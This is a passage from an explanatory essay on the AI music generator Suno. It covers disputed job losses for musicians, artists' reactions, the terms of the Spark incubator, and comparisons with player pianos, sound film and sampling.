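No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure commissions or session fees before and after tools like Suno became good. Lost work is hard to observe because a producer who generates a theme tune doesn't tell a composer that the job has gone. Music libraries' sales, advertising agencies' budgets and the musicians' union's records of paid sessions could show a fall. But researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of smaller advertising budgets and cheap stock music, which was pushing down prices long before Suno existed.

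### What musicians think of it

Musicians who use Suno tend to describe it as a way to reach ideas faster. Gatie wasn't impressed when he first tried it, but came back as it improved. He told Axios that AI "certainly has its faults" and that artists should help make it a net positive instead of complaining. In Science Friday's *AI music breaking onto charts*, the producer Timbaland, who has advised Suno, compares it to an assistant that rearranges his drums in ways he wouldn't have thought of.

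Telisha Jones, the poet behind Xania Monet, is the strongest example for Shulman because Suno let her add a voice and arrangements to her words, and the resulting songs reached the charts. She wrote the poems, so it would be unfair to say she just pressed a button. But her success doesn't show that nobody else lost out. A singer with a similar style might otherwise have had that place on the chart or been paid to sing the poems.

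Grimes has gone further than most artists in letting others use her identity. Since 2023 she has let people make songs with an AI version of her voice in return for half of the recording royalties, according to *Grimes says AI can make music* (Herrera, 2026). She considers this freeing, given that people clone voices anyway, but insists that humans must keep a central role. Her terms suit a star whose voice people would pay to use, but a session bass player has no comparable offer to make. At the same event Kyncl, whose company had licensed Suno, predicted that too much AI slop would lead audiences to seek services with only human music.

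The critics' main complaints are about consent and identity, and have little to do with whether hobbyists enjoy making music with AI. Stereogum reported that SZA condemned the use of her music to train AI models and has said that AI is exploiting Black artists. Doja Cat disavowed AI music after fans mistook generated tracks for hers, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno is paying grants to independent artists*.

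Suno also mishandled an advertisement featuring Mary J. Blige. The ad, which ran in early September 2026, was made to look like a candid studio session in which Blige saw what the software could do. Suno withdrew it after a hostile reaction online and claimed that it had been misled about her approval, according to Stereogum's *Suno Pulls Reviled Mary J. Blige Ad* (2026).

Some of the firmest opposition comes from students who haven't yet started their careers. When Berklee College of Music in Boston held its first AI Music Summit in June 2026, students took turns protesting outside, where they played music, handed out brochures and talked to people going in. Hypebot's *5 Insights From Berklee's AI Music Summit* (2026) quotes one of them, Theo Wheeler, as saying of the industry figures inside that "they're deciding it for the rest of us". Many of the speakers, though, were discussing narrower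 tools, such as software that separates the instruments in a recording. White told Scientific American that no group is more sceptical of generative music AI than conservatory students. They have an obvious interest in the value of trained musicians, but they also know better than most people what the training gives them.

### Spark

Spark, the incubator that Suno launched on 25 June, is its most direct offer to working musicians. In the blog post *Introducing Spark*, Suno executives Sinclair and Nguyen (2026) wrote that emerging artists "need more than tools" and promised them grants, marketing money and writing camps with established artists. Applicants must be adults without a record deal. According to Music Business Worldwide, the grants range from thousands to tens of thousands of dollars, which would pay for a good part of an independent album.

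In return, artists must publish at least one song on Suno made partly with its software, and promote it in short videos that clearly connect the song to Suno. They must also let other users remix their Spark songs, as RouteNote noted. Under the heading "Good Vibes Only", the fine print originally barred participants from ever portraying Suno, its staff or its products "in a negative light". *Suno Offers Cash As Formidable Lawyer Joins Artists' Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) adds that Suno could use their names and likenesses for promotion indefinitely, and that they could not work with rival AI music companies for 60 days after the programme. They also had to accept Suno's general terms, which include a class-action waiver, in the week that a prominent law firm joined independent artists' class action against the company.

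Suno seems to have changed the clause in response to the criticism. The music site mxdwn quotes a milder version that forbids participants only to "disparage Spark or its participants" and says that this doesn't stop them "speaking honestly about your experience in the program". If that is the current wording, a Spark artist could criticise how Suno trained its models, though one who hopes for another grant might not.

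Suno also says that Spark is meant to show how artists can work with its software, "not replace human artistry", and requires a meaningful contribution such as original lyrics, singing or playing, a higher standard than Suno sets for ordinary users. Spark could make a real difference to the artists Suno picks, but it can't compensate most of the composers and session players whose work Suno makes cheaper, because they will never be in it.

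### Player pianos and laptops

The player piano, which played music from a punched paper roll without a pianist, is a good precedent for what Suno sells. A 1909 advertisement promised music "without the least preparatory study". In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa had warned that such machines would make children "indifferent to practice". Scientific American points out that concert pianists and piano teachers kept their jobs, that people found new work recording and punching rolls, and that the young Fats Waller and Duke Ellington learned from the rolls. Sousa was too pessimistic, and some of today's warnings about amateurs may be as well.

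The legal history is less favourable to Suno. In 1908 the US Supreme Court held that a piano roll was part of a machine and not a copy of the composition, so manufacturers owed composers nothing. Congress changed the law a year later to require royalties. If the same happens with AI, companies may win in court and still have to pay royalties.

A piano roll also reproduced a particular piece. Someone who bought a roll of a Scott Joplin rag wanted Joplin's music, so the player piano could increase demand for his work. Suno's model learned from millions of recordings to make new songs that a customer can use in place of any of those recordings. When films got recorded sound in the late 1920s, cinemas dismissed thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films, because audiences had come for the film and didn't much mind where the music came from. The dismissal of cinema musicians is probably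 a closer precedent than the player piano for people who write background music.

Shulman's comparison with laptops holds for access to music-making. It also holds for job losses, which he leaves out, since drum machines and sampled strings took work from session players. But a laptop producer still had to decide where each sound went, and usually got better at it over the years. Sampling is the part of laptop production most like what Suno does, because both start from other people's recordings. Since the early 1990s, American courts have generally expected producers to license samples. Suno would answer that its songs contain no one else's audio, which is a real difference if the model hasn't memorised any.

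A licensed model such as v6 only partly fixes this comparison. A guitarist who played on Warner albums in the 1990s may now compete with software that was trained on her own playing, and the producer who no longer hires her has no reason to care whether the software was licensed.
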